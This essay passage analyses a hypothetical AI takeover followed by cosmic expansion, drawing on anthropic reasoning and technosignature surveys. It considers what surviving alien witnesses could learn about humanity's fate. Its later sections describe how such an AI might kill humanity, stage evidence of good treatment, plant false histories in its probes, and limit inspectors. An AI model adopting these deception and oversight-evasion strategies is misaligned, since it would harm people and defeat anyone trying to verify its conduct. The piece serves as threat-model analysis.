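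If an expander's territory holds at least 100,000 galaxies, and each produces even one human-stage civilization, then q, the fraction of those civilizations that go on to expand, can be no more than about one in 100,000. An AI spreading through that territory would come across at least 100,000 places where a quiet civilization had arisen. The number still alive would depend on how long such civilizations last.

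### How the Self-Indication Assumption changes the estimates

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) gives more weight to universes with more observers in our situation. Olson and Ord define that situation as being a human-stage civilization that arises in unoccupied space 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. The number of such civilizations is proportional to γg, where γ is the rate at which human-stage civilizations arise in unoccupied space and g is the share of space that is unoccupied. A higher γ produces more of these civilizations, but it also lowers g because expanders fill more of space.

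Slow expansion makes this conflict less severe, because human-stage civilizations can be common without expanders taking all the space. Olson and Ord write P(v) for the probability that one gives to each speed before this reasoning. Averaging over their wide range for γ, they find that SIA changes it as follows:

P(v) → P(v)/v³,

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose you think that expansion at 0.1c and at 0.9c are equally likely. SIA multiplies the odds in favour of the lower speed by 9³, or 729, and leaves you about 99.9% confident in it. An AI that expanded at 0.1c without rivals would preempt only one in a thousand of the latecomers in its light sphere, compared with 73% at 0.9c. SIA therefore implies much less narrowing than an engineer's best guess about speed would.

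A search for alien expanders that found nothing would weaken this result. If the search could have detected a fraction *frac* of the expanders whose light has reached Earth, the update becomes

P(v) → P(v)/(v³ + frac × (1 − v³)).

With the same two speeds, a search that finds nothing but could have found 10% of these expanders lowers confidence in 0.1c from 99.9% to 88%. If it could have found half of them, confidence falls to 63%. A complete search brings it back to 50%, because slow expanders should have been easy to see. If developing much faster spacecraft turned out to be feasible, Olson and Ord would also take that as evidence against SIA or against their cosmological model.

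SIA has much less effect on the number of frontier witnesses, since the number of neighbours in a filled universe doesn't depend on speed. The number of witnesses depends on whether space fills. Under Olson and Ord's assumptions, SIA implies that expanders already occupy half of space on average, whatever their speed. After a complete search that found nothing, the average would be v³/(1 + v³), which is 42% at 0.9c and 11% at 0.5c. Hanson and colleagues reach an estimate close to 42% by a different method.

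SIA also changes P(q) to P(q)/q, where q is the share of civilizations that expand. This lowers the expected value of q, and a lower q means more quiet civilizations for each expander. Olson and Ord treat the change as bad news for humanity, since one reason for a low q would be that most civilizations destroy themselves before they can expand. But a civilization destroyed by its own AI may still give rise to an expander, so AI takeovers would count towards a high q if they often end in expansion.

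### Rival rules for reasoning about observers

The main alternative to SIA is the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers that actually exist, for example everyone in civilizations that have not yet expanded. This gives more weight to a universe in which people like us make up a larger share of the group, rather than one that merely has more people like us.

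In 2022, Tristan Cook rebuilt Hanson's model with more detail about habitable planets and compared the two rules under three sets of starting assumptions, ranging from pessimistic to optimistic about how easily intelligent life arises. Under SIA, the chance that no other expander ever appears in a region the size of the observable universe was below 0.1% in every case. Under SSA, with the group limited to observers in pre-expansion civilizations, it was between 64% and 92%.

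So the same model and much the same evidence can imply either that an AI has neighbours on every side or that it probably has none. Cook's SSA results depend on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support intelligent life. If they can, SSA also makes other expanders likely, because expanders that soon fill the universe would explain why we exist so early. Hanson and colleagues implicitly use a form of SSA, and Cook thinks they concluded that the universe is crowded by changing the group of observers partway through their argument.

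In the simulated world that best fits Cook's evidence under both rules, one in 40 human-stage civilizations expands. About 7,000 expanders arise per observable universe, and they already hold around 22% of it. This world is a single best fit out of many simulated ones, so it is more useful as an illustration of what a crowded universe might look like than as a prediction of ours.

Cook prefers to ask how one should act rather than how likely each world is. An agent with exact copies in many places may treat its choice as settling what all of them do, and give more weight to worlds where those copies control more resources. Someone who wants to maximize total welfare should then act as if other expanders almost certainly exist, with about 40 in a region the size of the affectable universe. Someone who cares about average welfare should act as if there are probably none. An AI that simply wants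 more of something, such as computers or paperclips, is in roughly the same position as someone who cares about total welfare. If it reasons about its copies in this way, it should plan for other expanders.

In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, Maxime Riché (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to ask what would happen if humanity never expanded. He compares published estimates of how many spacefaring civilizations would arise per observable universe. His best guess is Cook's estimate, and his conservative case is a 2019 estimate by Lukas Finnveden, who allows for the possibility that life almost never starts and uses a median chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ on a suitable planet. Riché concludes that other civilizations would eventually take 84% of the resources humanity would otherwise have used, or 64% in the conservative case.

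These percentages are averages that give more weight to worlds where one's decisions matter more, so they are not the probability that an AI would have neighbours. They do support the point that rivals would do much of the preempting if the AI stayed at home. Riché adds that greater uncertainty about the density of civilizations tends to raise the percentages, as long as the range of densities considered includes about one civilization per reachable universe.

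Riché's result disappears if an agent considers only what its own actions cause and ignores its copies. An AI that reasoned this way would give most weight to worlds where it has the reachable universe to itself and there are no frontier witnesses. Riché finds that in those worlds, other civilizations would recover little of what the AI left unused.

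## What astronomical searches say about witnesses that already exist

Preemption removes only civilizations that have not yet arisen, so it raises the share of witnesses that are older than the takeover. Suppose an AI would have 100 older witnesses and 100 latecomers if it did not expand. If it expands at 0.9c without rivals, it preempts about 73 of the latecomers, which raises the older witnesses' share from 50% to 79%. Some of these older civilizations might already be visible from Earth, and astronomers have looked for them in several ways.

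### Waste heat from galaxies

A civilization that runs on starlight must eventually release that energy as heat. Freeman Dyson pointed this out in 1960, and astronomers now call any swarm of energy collectors around a star a Dyson sphere. A "Type III" civilization, which uses energy on the scale of a galaxy, would make its galaxy dimmer in visible light and brighter in the infrared.

Early searches could detect only extreme cases. In 1999, James Annis looked for galaxies that were fainter than expected from their other properties. In 2015, Roger Griffith and colleagues examined about 100,000 sources from WISE, a NASA infrared telescope. They could rule out only civilizations using at least 50–80% of their galaxy's starlight, because ordinary dusty galaxies also glow in the infrared. In 2016, Brian Lacki searched roughly three million galaxies and found nothing. His search reached much farther,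 to galaxies like the Milky Way about 2.3 billion light-years away, but it applied only to galaxies that were completely enclosed and almost as cold as empty space.

The largest recent survey is by Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*. For each of 19,617 galaxies, they treated all the infrared light that WISE measured as possible waste heat, which gives an upper limit on how much a civilization there could produce. They conclude that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies turn 21% or more of a typical galaxy's starlight into heat at around room temperature.

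In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) object that an upper limit of this kind can't identify a civilization, because it doesn't separate waste heat from the glow of dust. Huang and colleagues also leave out galaxies whose infrared colours suggest a bright central black hole or a burst of star formation, even though a Type III civilization could produce similar colours.

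Curtis and colleagues studied only 129 galaxies, but in much more detail. They fitted each galaxy's brightness at up to 24 wavelengths, from ultraviolet to infrared, with a model of its stars, dust and central black hole, and then checked whether adding Dyson spheres improved the fit. The visible starlight limits how much infrared the dust should produce, so an excess stands out. In tests with artificial waste heat added to the data, they could detect a civilization using 4–5% of the starlight in galaxies that have stopped forming stars, but in star-forming spirals it had to use about 20% to be detectable.

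Curtis and colleagues could explain the light from all 129 galaxies without Dyson spheres. They infer with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have a civilization using a quarter of its galaxy's starlight. This limit is weaker than the one from Huang and colleagues, but it rests on a better model of each galaxy.

These percentages treat every galaxy as a separate trial, which makes sense for civilizations that stay in their home galaxies. An expanding civilization would settle thousands of neighbouring galaxies, so if one galaxy is untouched, its neighbours probably are too. Observing 20,000 nearby galaxies therefore provides much less evidence about expanding civilizations than 20,000 independent trials would.

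### The Dyson sphere candidates

Astronomers have also searched for Dyson spheres around individual stars in the Milky Way. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) picked out seven candidates from about five million stars within 1,000 light-years. All seven are small red stars called M dwarfs, and they emit more infrared light than such stars should. A civilization that close would be an important witness. Probes travelling at 0.9c would reach it no more than about 110 years after the light from the takeover did.

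Follow-up observations have explained most of the candidates as chance alignments with distant galaxies. WISE images are too blurred to separate a star from a galaxy a few arcseconds away (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to three of the stars, labelled A, B and G. Sharper radio images in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) showed that the source near G was a distant galaxy with an active black hole, more than five arcseconds from the star.

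Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked the other six candidates and three newer ones against older images. They found strong evidence of a background object for B and C, and weaker evidence for A, E, F, H and J. Only candidates D and I showed no obvious sign of one.

In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) have since used the James Webb Space Telescope to observe candidates D and E, and found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. The excess infrared light came from these galaxies. Candidate I is now the only one without a confirmed background galaxy or signs of one, and it has not been studied in the same detail.

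Suazo and colleagues had calculated that there should be few such alignments among the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at longer infrared wavelengths. But some stars may have been in that group only because a background galaxy made them look brighter. Applying the same rate to all five million stars gives about six alignments within one arcsecond. Zackrisson and colleagues don't consider six realistic either, because other checks would have removed some of these cases. But they think faint, dusty galaxies could explain all seven original candidates.

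### Radio searches of other galaxies

Radio searches look for transmitters instead of waste heat. Lacki (2025), in *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations*, combined observations of galaxies that happened to lie behind the targets of earlier radio searches with counts of radio sources across the sky. Many galaxies full of artificial transmitters would produce an unexplained excess in those counts. He finds that fewer than about one in a million large galaxies can contain a Type III population of radio transmitters.

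This limit is much stricter than the infrared ones, but it applies only to civilizations that broadcast on an enormous scale. Civilizations that communicate by laser or narrow beams could exist without violating it. Lacki also assumes that civilizations do not migrate between galaxies in significant numbers, so his result doesn't directly constrain expanders.

### Why finding nothing says little about fast expanders

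With the quantities from the population models (α for the rate at which expanders appear, v for their speed and s for the opportunity they have had so far), Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, gives the expected number of expanders visible from Earth, those whose light has arrived before their probes, as

E = α(1 − v³)s.

If expanders already occupy half of space, αv³s equals ln 2, or about 0.69, and the formula becomes E = 0.69 × (1/v³ − 1). The table shows the result for four speeds. Its last column counts only expanders with some visible territory within 400 million light-years, roughly the range of the survey by Huang and colleagues. The figures are calculated from Olson's model and do not come from his papers.

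| Expansion speed v | Expected number visible in the whole sky | Chance that none is visible | Expected number within 400 million light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 0.8% | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 52% | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 77% | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 98% | 0.002 |

If you initially consider a half-occupied universe and an empty one equally likely, finding no expanders in a perfect search of the whole sky would lower your confidence in the half-occupied universe to under 1% if they expand at 0.5c, but only to 44% at 0.9c. Existing infrared surveys provide much weaker evidence. Even if they could detect every expander within 400 million light-years, finding none would lower your confidence only to 46% at 0.5c and 49.5% at 0.9c.

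Nearby surveys are a poor test because most of the volume in which an expander could have started is much farther away. Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, modelled 81 scenarios and found that in nearly all of them, an observer would have to look at least 250 million light-years away, and often much farther, to expect to see a single Type III civilization. If a survey with limited range found anything, it would most likely be the edge of a territory that had grown into view from farther away.

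In his earlier work on visible size, Olson found that the nearest visible expander's territory would typically cover around 1% of the sky, about 2,000 times the area of the full moon, although the figure varied by up to a factor of ten. *Why We Can't See Grabby Aliens* argues that an expander would look small only for a short time after its first light arrived, so we would see either something huge or nothing. A dedicated search could therefore look for large patches of unusual galaxies around a billion light-years away, without examining every faint galaxy.

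The Self-Indication Assumption gives a more optimistic answer. Using it, Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, calculates that the chance of at least one expander being visible is 1 − v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. This chance is 88% at 0.5c and 27% at 0.9c. Even if a complete search found no expanders, by his formula the expected share of space they eventually fill would still be about 95% at 0.5c and more than 99% at 0.9c. Olson considers the Self-Indication Assumption the weakest part of this argument.

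The speed of light also limits these searches, however good the telescopes are. As *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes, astronomers see distant galaxies as they were long ago, so only civilizations that arose very early could be visible there. Suppose that 500 million years ago an expander set out at 0.9c from a galaxy two billion light-years away. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, light from its departure will reach Earth in 1.5 billion years, but an AI that leaves Earth today at the same speed would meet it in about 860 million years. The AI could therefore encounter an expander that no telescope on Earth can detect now.

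### The dispute over hard steps

Because searches leave so much open, estimates of the number of older civilizations depend heavily on how hard it is for a planet to produce one. The physicist Brandon Carter's hard-steps argument, published in 1983, implies that it is extremely hard. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and Earth may stay habitable for roughly another billion. Evolution and the ageing of the Sun are largely separate processes, so it would be a coincidence if they normally took about the same time. If intelligence normally evolved much faster, humans should have appeared earlier. Carter concluded that it normally takes much longer than a star keeps a planet habitable. If so, most planets never produce intelligent life, and the rare exceptions tend to do so late.

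Suppose that evolution has to pass through n steps in order, and that each would take far longer on average than the time available. If step i has an average waiting time of τᵢ, the chance of completing all n steps by time t is approximately

tⁿ / (n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ).

This is where the n-th power in Hanson's model comes from. If there are six steps, and each takes on average ten times as long as the planet stays habitable, only about one planet in 720 million would complete them all in time.

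The formula also predicts that successful planets will have, on average, 1/(n + 1) of their habitable time left. Earth's figures would fit four or five steps, though one planet is very little evidence.

Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright challenged this argument in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025). Proposed hard steps include the origin of complex cells and of animals, which seem to have happened only once. Mills and his co-authors argue that an event can happen only once without being improbable. The first lineage to succeed may have prevented others from doing the same, or others may have succeeded too and died out without leaving a trace.

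They also have a different explanation for why humans took so long to evolve. Early Earth could not support animals, partly because its atmosphere had too little oxygen. In their account, each major development happened fairly quickly once the environment allowed it, so humans arrived "on time".

This account is plausible but unproven. Better evidence on whether the supposed hard steps happened only once would help test it. It also needs an explanation of why Earth's environment took most of the planet's habitable lifetime to become suitable for humans. If that delay was unusually short, intelligent life could still be rare even if no step in evolution was improbable.

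The two views differ more on how many older civilizations there are than on how old they are. If we ignore preemption, Hanson's model with six hard steps implies that half of the expanders that have started by now did so within the last 1.5 billion years. Olson's simplified timetable, which follows planet formation, gives 2.5 billion years. It is closer to the view of Mills and his co-authors, though it is not the timetable they propose. In both cases, many older civilizations would have had a head start of at least a billion years on humanity.

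If there are no hard steps, human-stage civilizations could be common. But the Milky Way appears unoccupied, which suggests that very few of them expand. Olson's model can be used to estimate how few, if every galaxy produces one human-stage civilization per billion years when conditions are best. With expansion at 0.9c, expanders would already occupy more than half of space if more than about one in 2.7 billion of these civilizations became expanders. So if Mills and his co-authors are right, an AI should expect many more older witnesses, nearly all of them quiet. It would also have less reason to expect powerful rivals, because Hanson uses hard steps to argue that humanity is early, and his estimate of how much space expanders already occupy depends on that argument.

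### Observers that searches would miss

Quiet civilizations could be numerous without any current search detecting them. Curtis and colleagues consider whether an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near the Milky Way, could detect humanity with their method. The astronomer could be confident of detecting us only once we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light-years of the Sun. A single complete Dyson sphere around the Sun would be too faint by a factor of about ten. The method therefore provides almost no evidence about how common civilizations like ours are.

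An older civilization could also have sent probes to the solar system. Curtis and colleagues note that settlers travelling at only 0.1% to 1% of the speed of light could cross a galaxy in one to 100 million years, so a civilization that arose in the Milky Way a billion years before us would have had plenty of time. An inactive probe a few metres across, among the asteroids or farther out, would be very hard to find, and nobody has searched more than a small part of the solar system closely enough to rule one out.

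The writer Magnus Vinding takes this idea further with his "silent cosmic rulers" hypothesis, in which an older civilization has already expanded through our part of the universe and controls it, but leaves it looking natural. Olson mentions a similar strategy, "stealth expansion", in which a civilization hides its growth until late in cosmic history to avoid influencing potential competitors. He doesn't find this a particularly compelling way around his predictions.

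The AI's expansion cannot preempt any of these observers. Probes in the solar system would have an unusually good view. Light from Earth reaches the asteroid belt in less than an hour, so a probe there could watch the takeover almost as it happened. It could also have recorded human history beforehand, and could send what it learned to other stars before the AI found the probe.

There are reasons to take hidden observers seriously. An advanced civilization could need few resources to build a self-replicating probe, and it might want to learn about younger civilizations without alerting them or changing how they develop. Silent rulers would also have left room for humans to evolve, so our existence is much weaker evidence against them than against ordinary expanders, even under the Self-Indication Assumption.

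However, silence would be difficult to maintain. Every colony would have to leave most of its stars unused for millions or billions of years, giving up a large amount of energy that would be useful for almost any goal. A single group that broke the rule could produce visible waste heat or start its own expansion. A ruler with firm control over the colonies might prevent this, but that adds another assumption to the hypothesis. Hidden probes are more plausible because they are small and require no agreement to leave a whole region untouched.

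The other difficulty is that nothing we observe specifically supports hidden observers. The sky would look empty if they existed, but also if nobody were there. Searches of the solar system could find a probe, but a failed search would rule out only probes large or active enough to notice. For now, estimates of how likely hidden observers are depend mostly on assumptions about how common older civilizations are and how many would choose to stay hidden.

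If silent rulers exist, they matter for the AI's expansion as well as for the number of witnesses. The AI would be sending its probes into space that someone else already controls. A ruler willing to intervene could stop them, and the AI might then preempt almost no other civilizations.

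## What a remaining witness could learn about humanity's fate

An expanding AI's remaining witnesses would struggle to find out what happened to people. Distant witnesses know Earth only by light that left it long ago, and they receive too little of it. Frontier witnesses can deal with the AI's machines directly, but they depend on evidence that the AI controls.

### How wide a telescope has to be

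Light spreads out slightly when it passes through an opening, and this blurs fine detail. A wider opening, or aperture, blurs it less. The aperture needed to make out a detail is

aperture ≈ 1.22 × wavelength × distance / size of the detail.

*Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets* (Turyshev, 2025) applies this formula to a planet like Earth 33 light-years away. In green light (550 nanometres), a map ten pixels across requires an aperture of about 162 km. An aperture a tenth as wide would just distinguish the planet's disc from a point. The required aperture grows in proportion to the distance, which gives the figures in the table. One astronomical unit (AU) is the distance from Earth to the Sun.

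| Smallest visible detail | Aperture in Andromeda | Aperture a billion light-years away |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's whole disc | 1.2 million km | 3.3 AU |
| 1 km | 106 AU | 0.7 light-years |
| 100 m | 1,060 AU | 6.7 light-years |
| 1 m | 1.7 light-years | 670 light-years |

A telescope in Andromeda would have to be almost as wide as the Sun to see Earth as more than a dot. At a billion light-years, it would have to be slightly wider than the orbit of Mars. Cosmic expansion stretches the light, which would add about 7% to the figures in the last column.

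Astronomers can combine the light from telescopes that are far apart to see about as much detail as they would with one telescope as wide as the distance between them. In *Are we visible to advanced alien civilizations?*, Osmanov (2023) calculates that telescopes 10 AU apart could make out a building ten metres across from 3,000 light-years away.

A star can also serve as a lens, because its gravity bends light that passes close by. *Direct Multipixel Imaging and Spectroscopy of an Exoplanet with a Solar Gravity Lens Mission* (2020) proposes using the Sun this way, so that a one-metre telescope could make a 100-by-100-pixel image of a planet 98 light-years away in 12 months. According to Turyshev, the telescope would have to be at least 550 AU from the Sun. The planet's light reaches the telescope through a narrow ring around the star, so the image is about as sharp as one from an aperture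 as wide as the ring. The ring around a star like the Sun is roughly wide enough for a witness in Andromeda to see Earth's disc. Making the ring ten times as wide requires a telescope 100 times as far from the star.

### Counting the photons

A sharp image also needs enough light. Turyshev calculates that a fully sunlit Earth 33 light-years away delivers 7.84 × 10⁻⁴ photons per second to each square metre of mirror, for each nanometre of wavelength. This rate falls with the square of the distance. A square metre of mirror in Andromeda would receive one photon from Earth about every 4,700 years in a 50-nanometre band of green light. At a billion light-years, it would receive one about every 760 million years.

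A single mirror wide enough to resolve Earth's disc would still collect about eight million photons per second in that band. This number is the same at any distance, because the mirror's area has to grow as fast as the light fades. It is also the same at any level of detail, because a patch half as wide sends a quarter of the light but takes a mirror with four times the area to resolve.

The shortage of light therefore affects only witnesses that can't fill the aperture with mirrors. If mirrors cover a millionth of it, each one-metre patch of the image delivers about eight photons per second. Roads and cities stay in place for years, so there is plenty of time to photograph them, but a person walking at one metre per second would cross a patch in the time it takes about eight photons to arrive.

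Even a millionth of the aperture needed to see 100-metre details on Earth from Andromeda is about 7% of the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance. For one-metre details, it is 700 times the area of that sphere. A civilization that could enclose its own star might therefore map Earth's cities from Andromeda, but it would have great difficulty seeing the people in them.

Witnesses inside the Milky Way have a better view. Osmanov assumes that identifying a building takes at least a million photons in an hour, and finds that from 3,000 light-years this requires telescopes several million kilometres wide. He estimates that only a civilization using its star's entire energy output could build them. Today it would see Earth as it was 3,000 years ago. If the AI took over tomorrow and expanded at nine-tenths of the speed of light, this civilization would see the takeover in 3,000 years,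 about 330 years before the probes arrived.

### What the light could show about people

A witness could identify the gases in Earth's atmosphere by splitting the planet's light into its colours, which takes much smaller telescopes than making an image. In Andromeda, mirrors with the same total area as a single mirror 8 km wide could collect 10,000 photons from Earth in a year. The mirrors would have to be more than 100 km apart to separate Earth from the Sun, and the witness would have to block almost all of the Sun's light, which is 1.5 billion times brighter than Earth's.

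When the Galileo spacecraft flew past Earth in December 1990, Carl Sagan and colleagues tested what such measurements reveal. According to their abstract, reproduced by Cowing (2023) in *A Search For Life On Earth From The Galileo Spacecraft*, the instruments found abundant oxygen, a pigment that absorbs red light over much of the surface, and far more methane than an atmosphere with that much oxygen should contain. Together these strongly suggested life, but the radio transmissions Galileo detected were the only sign of intelligence.

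Scientific American's *How Would We Know There's Life on Earth?* reports that the Galileo spacecraft's high-resolution images of Australia and Antarctica showed no signs of civilization. The Conversation's *Carl Sagan detected life on Earth 30 years ago* explains that this was partly bad luck, because the flight path put deserts and ice sheets in view and the spacecraft made its closest approach in daylight, when it couldn't see city lights.

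Sagan and Wallace (1970) had a better choice of pictures in an earlier study, *A Search for Life on Earth at 100 Meter Resolution*, which examined photographs that astronauts had taken from orbit. After correcting for cloud cover and the astronauts' choice of subjects, they estimated that about 1% of such photographs showed signs of life, mostly roads and the rectangular patterns of fields and towns. At a resolution of one kilometre, the figure was about 0.1%, and even the largest cities didn't show up. They concluded that at resolutions much coarser than one kilometre, pictures of the entire planet would not reveal life.

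If the AI killed everyone but left the forests and oceans alone, the oxygen, methane and pigment would remain, so Earth's spectrum would look much the same from a distance. Radio transmissions might stop, but they could also stop because living people had switched to cables and lasers. If the transmissions continued, the AI could be sending them. A witness could rule out human survival on Earth only if the AI did something drastic, such as stripping away the atmosphere, and even then people might be living somewhere else.

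Sharper images would help only a little. A witness that could see details 100 metres across might notice abandoned cities decaying over centuries, but machines could keep the roads clear and the fields planted without people. Images with details one metre across could show that something was walking around, but not whether it was free, healthy or content.

The problem is worse for minds that run on computers. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives the example of a deal in which someone in Andromeda promises to run copies of a person from Earth if computers on Earth are used to produce as much pleasure as possible. The two kinds of computing would probably look about the same from space, so neither side could easily check that the other was keeping its promise. For the same reason, a distant witness could not tell whether a warm computer housed happy people, miserable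 people or none.

### If the AI encloses the Sun

Almost all of Earth's visible light is reflected sunlight, so if the AI built a Dyson sphere inside Earth's orbit, Earth would go dark. A sphere outside Earth's orbit would hide the planet. In both cases, a distant witness would see an infrared source where the Sun had been.

That source would be easy to notice. *From the SpaceX Starlink megaconstellation to the search for Type-I civilizations* (2021) estimates that existing infrared instruments might detect even a planet-sized structure from up to 260 light-years away, and a complete shell would give off about as much energy as the Sun. But the heat would show only how much energy the AI was using, not whether any of it kept people alive.

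Enclosing the Sun also limits how much of humanity's later history anyone can watch from a distance. If the AI completed the shell 1,000 years after the takeover, a witness in Andromeda could watch those 1,000 years. So could a witness much farther away, though cosmic expansion would make events appear to unfold somewhat more slowly. A civilization that arose after those images had passed would see only the shell.

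Preemption removes only latecomers. If the AI encloses the Sun early, nearly all latecomers would have learned almost nothing about humanity by telescope anyway, so the AI gains from preemption mainly by stopping them from travelling to Earth to investigate.

An AI that wanted witnesses could leave Earth visible without giving up much energy. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and the AI could leave gaps in an outer shell so that others could see in. However, it would decide which directions the gaps faced and what observers could see through them. The only light it couldn't influence is light that left before the takeover, which shows how people lived until then.

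### What a frontier witness could check

A frontier witness can ask questions and examine the machines it meets. If it meets them a billion light-years from Earth, and the AI's probes crossed that distance in hops of three million light-years, about 330 generations of colonies separate those machines from the solar system. The machines may never have been near a human, and their information about humanity would come from records that the AI could have edited at every stop.

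The witness could ask to visit Earth, but the trip would take more than a billion years each way at nine-tenths of the speed of light. The visitors would spend all of that time in the AI's territory and could go only where it let them. Their report would be more than a billion years old when it got home.

The AI could instead keep some humans near the frontier, where other civilizations could meet them. Meeting them would be much better evidence that humans had survived than anything a telescope could provide. It would be weaker evidence about how the AI treated humanity as a whole, because the AI might have killed everyone on Earth and raised a small population for display.

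Defenders of the argument that an AI might spare humanity for its reputation recognize this problem and consider the possibility that the AI would alter people so that they always seemed content. If evidence of good treatment is hard to check and easy to fake, killing everyone and inventing the evidence might take fewer resources than sparing them. Other civilizations might expect this and stop asking for evidence, and then the AI would gain nothing by treating people well. The defenders have no strong answer and admit that this is one of the weaker parts of their argument. Their best reply is that an AI that really does spare its creators has a reason to welcome inspectors and keep durable records.

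That reply helps only if a dishonest AI couldn't do the same. Suppose that sparing humanity costs the AI *c*, faking it costs *f*, a witness would detect the fake with probability *p*, and detection would cost the AI *L*. Of the two, the AI does better by really sparing humanity if

c < f + pL.

If real treatment takes a millionth of the AI's resources more than a fake, and detection would lose it 1% of them, the two options are equally good for the AI when the chance of detection is one in 10,000. Inspectors therefore don't have to be very good at spotting fakes, as long as someone inspects and would act on what they found. The AI could lower *p* by choosing what inspectors see and lower *f* by improving its fakes.

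The defenders also point out that if sparing humanity takes so little, an AI with bad intentions toward its neighbours might do it too. The survival of humans would then be weak evidence of how the AI will treat those neighbours. The defenders suggest that much more generous treatment of humans would be a better signal, but a witness would then have to check how well people live, which is harder to verify than whether they exist.

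### Reading the AI's mind

The futurist Adam Ford's case for deep auditability offers a way around staged evidence. Deep auditability means that others could learn what an AI had done by examining the AI itself, however it chose to present its past. Ford assumes that mature civilizations can read the history of any mind. If they can, altering people to look happy wouldn't help the AI, because the witness could find the decision to alter them in the AI's memory.

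This is a strong assumption, because a witness can recover a mind's past from its present state only if the past left traces there, and an AI might erase them or rebuild itself without them. Missing traces could suggest deliberate erasure, but a mind that has copied and repaired itself for hundreds of millions of years would also have lost some by accident.

Distance makes deception even easier. Before sending out probes, the AI could give them a false history in which humanity flourished, and the colonists at the frontier would believe it. A witness that read their minds perfectly would find that they sincerely believed the story, and would have to trace it back through hundreds of generations of colonies to find its source. Deep auditability would work much better if the witness could examine the systems that made the original decisions, but the AI would control access to those.

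There is little present-day evidence on what a mature civilization could read. *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that humans are currently bad at reading AIs' thoughts. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to do better with each other. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of the supplement, argues that AIs might inspect each other's minds to check for honesty, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or build a third AI together to represent the interests of both.

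Yudkowsky and Soares start from the same ability as Ford but reach a different conclusion. If a civilization could inspect the AI's intentions directly to learn whether it will keep an agreement, it would no longer need living humans as evidence, and the AI would have less reason to keep them. The AI's history would matter only to a witness that cared about humanity's fate for its own sake, or that thought the past revealed something that inspecting present intentions would miss.

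The defenders reply that mutual inspection is dangerous. An AI that opens its mind to a stranger may reveal its abilities, its goals and weaknesses that the stranger could exploit. It doesn't know whether the other side is more advanced, or whether the trustworthy-looking mind it is shown is fake. But it can point to the humans it has spared without opening its mind to inspection.

This reply is convincing as long as the two sides know little about each other. It also weakens Ford's case, because if inspection is dangerous, even an AI with nothing to hide might refuse it, so refusal would not prove guilt. But the reply has two gaps. First, building a third AI together might reveal less than opening one's own mind, although each side would have to disclose something about its goals and check that the other had not tampered with the result. Second, spared humans are not entirely outside the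 AI's defences. Checking on them thoroughly means travelling through its territory, where a visitor could learn a great deal about its industry and weapons.

Forethought's proposal for human space settlement shows how much access reliable checking might need. It calls for every probe to carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" that would stay in the new colony, monitor its computers and factories, and enforce a short list of rules. The nightwatchman would have to remain more powerful than everyone else there to do this. An expanding AI would be very unlikely to give a rival that kind of power over its territory, and a weaker inspector might see only what the AI wanted it to see.

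### Whether expansion leaves better informed witnesses

Frontier witnesses would know far more about the AI than distant ones. They could study its machines, test its promises and learn how it behaves toward a neighbour. But they would have an advantage over distant witnesses in learning what happened to humanity only if they could read minds or records that the AI had not been able to alter.

They could also compare the AI's story with old light, because light from the takeover reaches a rival's leading colonies before the fronts meet. At a billion light-years from Earth, a civilization holding thousands of galaxies could probably build a telescope array 3.3 AU across, or a smaller one to measure Earth's atmosphere. It could use this light to catch the AI in a crude lie, such as a claim that Earth's forests had survived when the oxygen had disappeared, but not to check a claim that people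 were happy.

The civilizations lost to preemption might have learned more than a remaining witness could. If the AI had never left the solar system, they could have sent expeditions with their own instruments through space it didn't control. The AI might still have kept them away from Earth or destroyed the evidence, but they could have looked for relics elsewhere in the solar system and compared findings with other visitors. After the AI has expanded, anyone who wants to investigate has to cross its territory first.

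Expansion therefore probably leaves witnesses that know more about the AI but are less able to check independently what it did to people. If many civilizations could read the AI's mind, a witness at the frontier might learn more about humanity's fate than any expedition could. It would also have less need for that knowledge when deciding whether to trust the AI.

Older probes hidden in the solar system, if there are any, would be an exception. From 2 AU away, a one-metre telescope could show no details on Earth smaller than about 200 km across, which is too coarse for watching people. But a probe could have listened to human broadcasts and moved closer when they changed.

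## Whether the remaining witnesses would care how humanity was treated

A witness that knows what the AI did to humanity might still do nothing about it. It might respond because it values humans, or weak species in general. It might also respond without caring about humans, because their fate is evidence of how the AI behaves toward anyone it can safely harm. The chance of either response depends on which civilizations remain, and the AI's expansion leaves an unusual selection of them.

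### Which civilizations reach the frontier

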